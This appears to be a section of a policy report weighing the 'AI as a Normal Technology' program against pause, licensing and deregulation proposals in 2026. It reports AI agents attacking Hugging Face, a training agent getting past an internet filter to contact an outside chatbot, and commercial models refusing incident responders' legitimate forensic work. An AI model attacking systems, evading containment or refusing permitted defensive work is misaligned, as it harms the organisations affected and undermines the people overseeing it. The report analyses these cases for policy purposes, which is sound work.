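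The order met all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria for an extraordinary intervention. The government acted on an anticipated harm, placed the burden on a company and its customers, and used an executive directive. In their essay, published on 21 May according to their newsletter's feed, Kapoor and Narayanan had warned that governments might soon control which AI products companies could release. They called export controls on chips "modest", but the June order worked more like a release license. In the letter ending the order, the government told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment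 of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The case supports the program's concern about expanding state power better than its claim that restrictions are unenforceable. Anthropic obeyed within hours, so a government can clearly stop a large domestic company from selling a model, but it could not stop people from using other models with the same abilities. The 18 days did not work as an adaptation buffer either, because defenders lost access to the model along with everyone else.

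The suspension is weaker evidence against licensing by statute. Anthropic objected to the order but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), a statement by a security group that helped draft an open letter against the order, also accepts that governments have a right to regulate their companies. A law with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal could have avoided much of the damage. Anthropic instead promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about bypasses and computing power for tests. Early access for testing is the kind of voluntary arrangement that Kapoor and Narayanan rate low on their scale.

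### Pausing and pacing

A pause stops frontier development for a time, while pacing slows it deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 list of nonproliferation measures does not include a pause, and their 2026 essay on extraordinary intervention does not discuss one. But their reasoning counts against a pause, because they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so slowing the development of new methods would have little effect on either.

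People who run AI companies tend to raise a different difficulty, that nobody can slow down alone. Hassabis and Amodei both said they would prefer a slower pace but would need others to join them, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country took part, Hassabis said, "I think so." But Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September 2026 that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

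In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies, including senior staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The blogger Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says most signatories want AI to progress at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, but want to avoid the far greater speeds that might follow if AI took over AI research. If the program's view of AI is right, no such acceleration is coming, and tools to prevent it would rarely be needed.

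By September, some company leaders were asking for more. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Altman promised to match that. The evaluators would produce evidence, which the program favors, but neither company agreed to a particular pace of development.

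**What the companies stopped.** The pauses of 2026 were narrower than the word suggests:

- **OpenAI, August.** After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The Shift's *OpenAI pauses Frontier Training* reported that its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the run started again on 28 August.
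- **Anthropic, summer.** Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
- **OpenAI, September.** An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had added enough safeguards.

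Each company decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. These pauses could still reduce the risk of another escape, because a system that isn't running can't break out. They could do little about misuse, since other developers kept working. In its account of the July attack, OpenAI listed "pacing capabilities when needed" among its safeguards, but it also expected open models to reach similar capabilities soon. Requiring every leading developer to meet organizational standards before continuing could slow all of them without a mandatory pause.

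MIRI's researchers think none of this is enough. Scher and colleagues argue that developers don't know how to align a superintelligence and may get no second chance, so governments should prevent anyone from building one until researchers solve the problem, which could take decades. They consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They admit that their treaty lacks political support and would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the 10% figure as a basis for policy, but MIRI has a serious answer to their objection about enforcement, which is that if a treaty covered nearly all large clusters, there would be no rival four months behind.

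In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose a less drastic first step, in which governments build an "Off Switch" (the legal, technical and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development) before deciding whether to use it. In their judgment, the current light-touch approach carries a high risk of both misuse and loss of control, while building an Off Switch and then halting development carries a low risk of both. They are also pessimistic about relying on defense, because biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against.

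The Off Switch is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss than an immediate halt, because they want governments to be ready to adapt if AI's trajectory changes. A government that waited for an emergency to start locating chips and training inspectors might be too late. But a working Off Switch would require permanent monitoring of large computing clusters, even if nobody ever used the switch. A government could start with the least restrictive parts, such as research on verification and a register of the largest data centers, and limit training only once it had evidence to justify doing so.

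## Weighing the harms that catastrophe-driven policy is said to cause

An Off Switch would have a drawback even if nobody used it, because inspectors would have to watch large computing clusters permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor think many policies meant to prevent an AI catastrophe do harm of their own, and that some make a catastrophe more likely. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they warn of concentrated markets, weaker defenses, less safety research and AI systems with more power than they need. In their 2026 essay, they also warn of growing state power. Other critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes. Few of these policies have become law, so much of the evidence comes from what AI companies have done voluntarily and how governments have used older powers.

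### Concentration and shared flaws

If a license is expensive or slow to get, fewer companies will develop leading models, and more products will depend on each one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Most personal computers ran it, so a worm (a program that copies itself between machines) could spread worldwide through a single flaw. Similarly, a trick that makes a language model ignore its instructions might work on every product built on that model.

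The Windows example shows the danger of everyone using the same software, but not that regulation causes such uniformity. Windows became dominant without any licensing rule. AI is also concentrated, and SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes a complaint that the leading closed laboratories are "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue". People concerned about catastrophe can therefore reply that concentration exists without their policies.

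They can also reply that rules for the largest developers are narrow. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train, so a small company with a cheap model would have had no new duties. Preparing safety documents would add little to the cost of a $100 million model, but waiting months for a license could do much more damage to a company trying to catch up with the leaders. The concentration argument is considerably stronger against licenses than against disclosure rules.

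Open models don't automatically solve the problem either. A thousand products built on one open model share its flaws, and the model's developer cannot force anyone to install a corrected version. Having several good models to choose from does protect users.

Government orders have already shown the danger of relying on one supplier. When officials restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had to switch it off for every customer at once. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models now face legal risk and disruption because of the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. An organization can reduce this risk by keeping a second company's model tested and ready.

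### When models refuse to help defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 that if developers trained models to refuse security work, defenders would lose useful tools while determined attackers built their own. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported that its security team had run into such refusals while investigating a break-in by AI agents, later identified as OpenAI's. The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 actions, and the team wanted AI to help reconstruct what had happened, find out which passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

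According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, which also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

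Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the commercial models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun its forensic work with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

No law required these refusals. Anthropic had put Fable back on sale on 1 July with a stricter filter, developed in response to the government's June order, and the attack began on 9 July. The new filter may have contributed to the refusals, but Opus, which the June order had not covered, also refused. The safeguards were meant to stop criminal hackers rather than to prevent human extinction, so the episode is direct evidence about the harms of safeguards against misuse, but only indirect evidence about policies aimed at superintelligence.

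Some people drew much broader conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that defenders need open models because they can use them without anyone's permission. He has an interest in that conclusion because his business depends on open models. In its written disclosure, Hugging Face was more restrained, saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a model they can run themselves chosen and tested before an attack.

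Sacks also publicized a claim that Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, had fixed 15 critical security bugs that American models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE points out that the only source for this claim is one developer.

The case should worry even people who reject the idea that AI is a normal technology. The blogger oliviahelens, who rejects it, wants Western countries to control the direction of AI and to avoid slowing their own defenses. When an American company needs a Chinese model to investigate an attack, that works against both goals.

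Supporters of the safeguards could reply that they also stop some attackers. Nobody knows how many, so one blocked investigation is not enough to show that the safeguards do more harm than good. Hugging Face still contained the attack. Providers could reduce the problem by vetting security teams in advance and giving them fewer restrictions, as Anthropic began to do more widely in October. But vetting does not help companies that have never applied or that can't send stolen credentials to an outside provider. For them, an open model may be the only one that works. A ban on open weights could take this option away from American security teams, while attackers abroad could keep using models they had already downloaded.

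Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that if only a few companies can build leading models, only their researchers will have the deep access that some safety work requires. Outsiders can send questions to a closed model, but they can't inspect or retrain it as they could an open one. Safety measures can also limit research inside a company. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted an internal prototype, the most capable model known to have taken part, and restricted researchers' access to it. That is a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it makes the system harder to study.

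Supporters of restrictions can answer that a law could bar a model's public release and still require its developer to give outside researchers access. This would preserve some research, though researchers would have to work on the developer's terms unless the law also protected their independence.

### The growth of state power

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that state power will accumulate. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that governments that answer each dangerous new technology with new controls may end up with permanent authority over what people can build, publish and study.

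The fullest example of such harms in "AI as a Normal Technology" is the encryption controls of the 1990s. Besides limiting exports, the US government proposed that encryption products include a "backdoor" through which officials could always read private messages. It also investigated a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act, a law on weapons sales. Opponents protested by wearing T-shirts printed with the source code of an encryption method. The shirts showed that software is also text, so restricting it restricts what people can publish.

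Senator Dianne Feinstein's 1995 bill raised the same difficulty, because its first draft covered any description of bomb-making on the internet, including one by a chemistry teacher.

In both examples, governments overreached, but other institutions corrected the mistake. Lawmakers narrowed the bomb-making bill before it passed, and court rulings and executive action undid the encryption controls. Kapoor and Narayanan's counterexample, the surveillance powers that grew after terrorists began using dynamite, is better evidence for the fear that emergency powers accumulate, because those powers lasted. Three selected cases can't show how often emergency powers become permanent.

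People worried about catastrophe would add that the stakes are different, because encryption protects most of its users, whereas an AI model could help someone make a virus that kills millions of people. The comparison still partly holds, because officials in the 1990s were also worried about a serious danger, and the restrictions they wanted would have damaged a technology that online banking now depends on.

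Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the Pentagon's decision in March 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" as an example of state control. The facts do not fit an explanation based on fear of catastrophe. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* traces the dispute to a $200 million contract. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

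The designation rested on two laws, and two courts reached different results. In August a federal court in California rejected the designation under one law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, which covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority decided that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the ruling as depending "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy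 of AI safety, led to the designation.

The Pentagon had punished a company for keeping safeguards. The courts disagreed about whether this was retaliation, but neither found that the Pentagon had acted to prevent an AI catastrophe. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes an October filing in which 17 former officials argued that the ruling would discourage other developers from adopting safeguards. They also objected that the formal finding came four days after the government announced its decision.

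The case does support a different argument for limiting state power. Congress passed the law behind the Washington ruling in 2018 to protect federal technology from tampering, and officials used it to win a dispute over contract terms. National Law Review warns that the court's reasoning could apply to any supplier that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Officials with broad licensing powers over AI might also use them for unrelated purposes. But the Pentagon relied on an existing law, so rejecting AI licensing would not have prevented its actions in this case.

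Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also has a weaker link to fears of catastrophe. A think tank supporting the Pentagon has cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). Warnings about AI can therefore help justify government action that their authors oppose. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

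The June order against Fable 5 is better evidence for Kapoor and Narayanan, because officials acted on a feared danger from the model itself. The order also led to commitments that outlasted it. DW reports that the government lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them. These commitments may be sensible, but the government obtained them by blocking a product, without a law that set out what it could demand. Even here, the feared danger was hacking rather than the loss of human control over AI.

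### Diverted attention

Critics have long argued that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and surveillance. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) complained that safety concerns had "completely hijacked popular discourse and policy conversations about AI" in September 2026. He thinks this happens at least once a year and blames language that makes software sound like a mind, which he says misdirects public concern and regulation. His article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure whether concern about other harms fell.

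Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. If catastrophic headlines distracted people, those who read them should have become less worried about immediate harms.

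The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms. Overall, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to divide between immediate and catastrophic risks.

The survey is weaker evidence about news coverage and politics, where space and time are limited. A newspaper has one front page, and a committee that spends a hearing on superintelligence can't use the same hours to discuss hiring software. The participants also read a few headlines, while Sinha describes years of repeated warnings. A study of hearings, budgets and news coverage over time would test his claim more directly.

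Narayanan and Kapoor report that US state legislators introduced about 700 AI-related bills in 2024, the year of the SB 1047 debate, and that dozens passed. The debate did not stop other AI legislation, but the total doesn't show how many bills there would have been without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's version of the argument is mainly about defenses. They say that relying on nonproliferation draws attention away from protecting the systems that attackers target, and that safety research concentrates too heavily on what models can do. Hoes and Gilardi studied neither problem. But fear of catastrophe can also create useful pressure. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2026 essay for AI as Normal Technology that the safety community "deserves credit for keeping up pressure on companies" after the summer's loss-of-control incidents.

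### Safety designs that make AI more powerful

Another alleged harm is that some safety measures give AI systems more of the power that people fear. For example, a model asked to write an email could better guess whether the email is for marketing or phishing if it could read the person's web searches, messages and files. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this access violates the principle of least privilege and that an attacker who tricked the model could steal the data.

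They have the same concern about letting a model decide which requests are safe and overrule the organization using it. Developers might go further and build organizations of AI agents under their control, to work alongside human organizations instead of inside them. Each step might seem safer than trusting customers, but together these steps would give AI systems more autonomy, information and resources.

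The refusals at Hugging Face show how a developer might be drawn in this direction. The developer could prevent such refusals by giving the model enough information about a company to recognize its security team, or by vetting the team in advance and letting the team decide what to analyze. Either could solve the immediate problem, but only the first gives the model more data and more responsibility.

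So far, there is more evidence that companies collect extra data for safety reasons than that they give models more autonomy for safety reasons. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. It acknowledged that this harmed its relationship with customers. Stored conversations are a privacy risk, but keeping them for monitoring doesn't make the model more powerful.

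Many people who fear catastrophe would reject the riskier designs too. MIRI's proposed treaty would stop the development of more powerful systems, and AI control researchers want to limit what agents can access. The objection therefore applies to safety measures that rely on the model's own judgment, and hardly at all to a pause.

### Observed harms and irreversible ones

The table separates what has happened from what critics predict, and from harms that would require the strictest proposals. The classification is this report's.

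| Alleged harm | Observed by late 2026 | Predicted | Only under the strictest proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | One order cut off all Fable 5 customers | Licenses leave fewer developers, whose flaws affect more products | Law reserves frontier development for a few approved companies |
| Blocked defenders | Commercial models refused forensic work | Attackers gain a lasting advantage | Defenders may not use open models |
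| Lost research | OpenAI restricted access to one prototype | Outsiders fall behind company researchers | Officials limit what researchers may publish |
| State power | Officials blocked a model without a statutory review process | Temporary controls become permanent | Every release needs approval |
| Diverted attention | Experiments found no fall in concern about immediate harms | Legislators neglect present harms | None |
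| More powerful AI | Only extra data storage | Models get more autonomy and private data to judge requests | None |

People concerned about catastrophe can answer all of these objections by saying that small harms are worth accepting to avoid an irreversible loss. Fable 5 came back after 19 days, and a legislature can repeal a bad licensing law, but nobody can reverse human extinction. This argument is strong against the observed harms, most of which were brief or fixable. It is weaker against a permanent expansion of state power, because a government that controls who may build AI could use that control to resist losing it.

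The reply also assumes that each harm comes with some protection. Commercial models' refusals to examine the July attack made Hugging Face's defense harder and did nothing to restrain the agents that had carried it out. Someone who considers extinction a serious possibility has as much reason as anyone to fix that problem. AI companies could start by vetting the security teams of likely targets before the next attack.

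## Telling the program apart from deregulation

Opponents of AI regulation use many of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about the harms of restricting AI. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants a federal law that targets harmful uses of AI and leaves its development alone (Marketplace, *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI*, 2025). Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulators are right to concentrate on use, but in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay they make an exception for transparency requirements on developers. The two programs oppose similar things, so readers can tell them apart by the rules each would keep or add.

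### Why each side opposes restrictions

Accelerationism is the view that society should develop technology as fast as it can. Its best-known statement is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen Horowitz co-founder Marc Andreessen published in October 2023. He calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", according to 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. He means people whom a delayed AI system could have saved. Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine. That objection is weaker now that some company leaders want to pace frontier development, which could also slow AI in those fields because the same models serve many fields.

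Like people who fear superintelligence, Andreessen expects AI to be enormously powerful. He wants it sooner, while they want to delay it or make it safe first. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that expectation, and their account of diffusion also weakens his argument about lost lives. If patients wait mainly for clinical trials, approvals and changes in hospitals, a better model will not save many of them until those steps speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't want every use of AI to spread, and they describe many of the uses by the US Department of Government Efficiency as "dubious".

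US officials more often justify deregulation by the race with China. Announcing the AI Action Plan in July 2025, President Trump called for "one commonsense federal standard that supersedes all states", as quoted in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*. Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of competition gives countries little reason to neglect safety, because when a hospital or an airline uses a badly tested AI system, most of the victims live in the country that allowed it. They compare AI to nuclear power, though only with regard to accidents. Nuclear power never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons, and its accidents turned the public against it in many countries.

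### The measures compared

Some advocates of less regulation disagree with Andreessen. The Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* argues that governments should enforce the laws they already have. It objects to transparency rules that single out large developers and to extra scrutiny of AI in hiring and housing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, mainly wants a single set of national rules. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

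| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | Advocates of deregulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Require them of developers of high-stakes systems | Reason Foundation objects to rules aimed at large developers |
| Liability | Useful, but causation is often uncertain and lawsuits can deter useful technology | Rely on general law |
| Sector rules | Enforce existing rules and add new ones where AI creates a gap | Enforce existing rules and avoid new ones aimed at AI |
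| State laws | No published position on overriding them | Override or freeze many of them |
| Open models | Support them, with caution | The AI Action Plan encourages them |
| Taxes on AI companies | Consider them, to fund journalism and the arts | CCIA expects faster adoption to raise revenue |
| Safety nets | Strengthen them for people who lose by automation | Andreessen expects markets to pay for welfare and rejects a universal basic income |
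| Competition | Promote it, partly through open models | Andreessen opposes monopolies but also most regulation |

The programs look most alike on sector rules, since both start from existing law, but they differ when existing law doesn't cover a new use. Narayanan and Kapoor write that when AI enters a new high-stakes area, "we can and must regulate" it. The Reason Foundation would regard many such rules as singling out AI. A state that found no law covering companion chatbots would therefore get opposite advice from the two programs.

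Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from CCIA on where the money would come from. About $561 billion of CCIA's estimate is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure based on the group's own assumptions. If firms adopt AI slowly mainly because they have to reorganize their work, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, overriding state laws would raise much less than CCIA estimates. The tax the two propose on AI companies could fund journalism directly, even if the economy grew no faster.

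### Preemption

Preemption means federal law overrides state law. A federal "ceiling" stops states from going further than the federal rule, while a "floor" lets them add stronger protections. Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters later cut it to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and made it a condition of new federal broadband money. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The Institute for Law & AI says the moratorium would have nearly eliminated state regulation aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the AI Action Plan endorsed a more limited form of preemption. Carnegie thought universal preemption "likely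 unnecessary for now".

The Trump administration then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to preempt state law. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

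Congress has moved toward a compromise. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the organizations and people that use AI.

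In November, Trahan published a summary, but not the full text, of a revised bill that turns the ceiling into a floor. Democrats had just won majorities in both chambers and will take control in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At a panel on 1 December, Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia still objected to a three-year preemption because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

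Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have published a position on preemption. Neither of their Knight First Amendment Institute essays discusses it, and *At a glance*, their list of their main essays up to August 2026, has no title on the subject.

Narayanan and Kapoor's principles give some guidance on federal limits to state AI laws. They favor several regulators over one, and their favorite example, self-driving cars, depended on a state's power to act, because a California agency suspended Cruise's driverless permits. But they also opposed California's SB 1047, which regulated the development of models. A federal law that stopped states from licensing models but left them free to regulate uses would fit the program well. The moratorium proposed in 2025 does not fit it, because it would have removed state rules about use without replacing them.

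The December 2025 order is harder to classify. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan treat bypassing normal lawmaking as one mark of an extraordinary intervention. Their test concerns restrictions on liberty, while the order aims to remove restrictions on companies. But they use this criterion because people should be able to hold lawmakers accountable, and that reason applies equally when a president tries to remove rules that elected state legislatures passed.

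### How to classify a proposal

Four questions separate the program from deregulation better than a sponsor's party or view of AI:

1. Which rules would the proposal remove, and what would replace them?
2. Would regulators and the public learn more or less about what developers do?
3. Could a regulator or court still act against a harmful use?
4. Would anyone get money or staff to build defenses or help displaced workers?

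Utah's HB 286 shows why the questions are useful. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia's bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. None of these provisions required permission to train or release a model. The White House still told Utah's senate leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. The program recommends most of the bill's duties, so it would be a mistake to assume that Narayanan and Kapoor want the same thing as the administration and would also oppose it.

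| Proposal | Rules it would remove | Rules it would add | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most state laws aimed at AI | None | Deregulation |
| December 2025 order | State laws that the task force defeats in court | None for developers | Deregulation |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New state duties in three areas | Federal rules for the largest developers | Depends on how strong the federal rules are |
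| FRONTIER Act, November summary | Only weaker state rules | Federal rules as a minimum | The program |
| Utah HB 286 | None | Safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower rights | The program |
| White House Accord | None | Voluntary controls and audits | Neither |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, resembles the program on paper. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Narayanan and Kapoor support auditing, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It could still produce useful evidence if the auditors publish their findings. It would serve deregulation if Congress accepted it in place of state laws.

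OpenAI's 2026 policy blueprint combines resilience, the center of Narayanan and Kapoor's program, with federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption would limit what states can require of OpenAI, so the company has a commercial interest in it. A government can adopt the resilience measures and decide on preemption separately, because improving hospital security, for example, doesn't depend on whether state laws are preempted.

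### Regulation against innovation

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption, common among advocates of deregulation, that each new rule slows innovation. They call the choice between regulation and innovation a "false tradeoff", and say the same of the choice between regulation and diffusion. Badly drafted rules can block useful AI, but they argue that good ones build the trust it needs to spread, as the law on electronic signatures did. On this view, the effect of regulation depends more on what the rules require than on how many there are.

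The claim that the tradeoff is false is persuasive in general, but some individual rules do involve one, as the 13-month review of Bayesian Health's sepsis tool did. The general claim does not show that a particular rule is worth the delay it causes.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, questions the race argument more directly in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, and asks whether deregulation would provide it. He identifies three assumptions behind the idea that it would.

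The security argument for deregulation depends on it producing a lasting lead. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, so a country would give up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same short lag to argue against restricting models. If a lead lasts only months, neither restricting models nor deregulating can provide security for long. An accelerationist could answer that a few months would be decisive if AI began to improve itself, but this depends on the rapid takeoff that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

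The argument for deregulation also assumes that regulation slows companies down substantially. Abiri's evidence against this is weaker because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. One review he cites found that those rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. AI companies face different costs, so this finding is a reason to doubt the assumption but not to reject it.

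Finally, the extra speed has to make the country safer overall. Abiri argues that deregulation would expose it to cyberattacks and disinformation first, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of his concern about attacks, but they would put the defenses outside the model. They would not rely on his argument about uncontrollable AI, which they consider speculative. The case against racing is strong without it, because the lead would be brief even if AI remained an ordinary tool.

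### Objections to the word "normal"

The program is easier to confuse with deregulation because of its name. Derek Thompson wrote that he could understand a plan to treat AI as "normal" and "let Nvidia export powerful chips to China". Kapoor and Narayanan had not proposed allowing such exports, and they consider the existing chip controls modest.

Paul Ohm's Jotwell review predicts that the phrase will lead to "constructive misinterpretation", which he regards as an advantage because he thinks it can unite people who agree on little else, from scholars of racial bias to state legislators who oppose preemption. The phrase also puts the burden of proof on those who say AI is unlike any earlier technology. But a phrase this broad can also attract supporters of preemption, who may take "normal" as a reason to leave companies alone. Ohm's list covers people who could use the phrase, so it isn't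 evidence of where "AI as a Normal Technology" stands on state laws.

The education writer Audrey Watters objects for a different reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), she argues that the phrase "normal technology" presents AI as the next step in inevitable progress and hides the companies, governments and military interests that shape AI. She contrasts the phrase with *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book about AI that doesn't work as advertised, and asks what changed. She acknowledges that her reading may be ungenerous.

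It is ungenerous in one respect, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own future. In their guide, they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction" and emphasize that political choices could produce very different outcomes. But they also agree with AI's promoters that AI "is not going away". Their program explains how a school could adopt AI more safely, but offers much less to a school that would prefer not to adopt it. For example, a sector regulator can ban a harmful use of AI, but that doesn't help a teacher who thinks a harmless use is a waste of money.

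Other critics reject the name because they think AI is too important for it. The blogger oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035. But she thinks it matters more whether AI will change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has, and she expects that it might. She still finds many of their policies sensible. A legislator can vote for incident reporting or stronger hospital security without deciding whether AI is a normal technology.

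## The objection that frontier development is left ungoverned

Most rules in Narayanan and Kapoor's program take effect when somebody uses AI for a particular purpose. The first organization to use a frontier model is usually the company that built it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, before or without releasing them to the public. People who expect superintelligence think the greatest danger could arise there. Their objection to the program has four premises:

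1. A developer could lose control of a dangerous AI system inside its own company, before it has a product to sell.
2. Sector regulators oversee uses such as diagnosis and driving, so they would not see this coming.
3. Resilience helps only with harms that a society can survive and learn from, and this harm might not be one of them.
4. A capable misaligned system could defeat the defenses that the program places outside the model.

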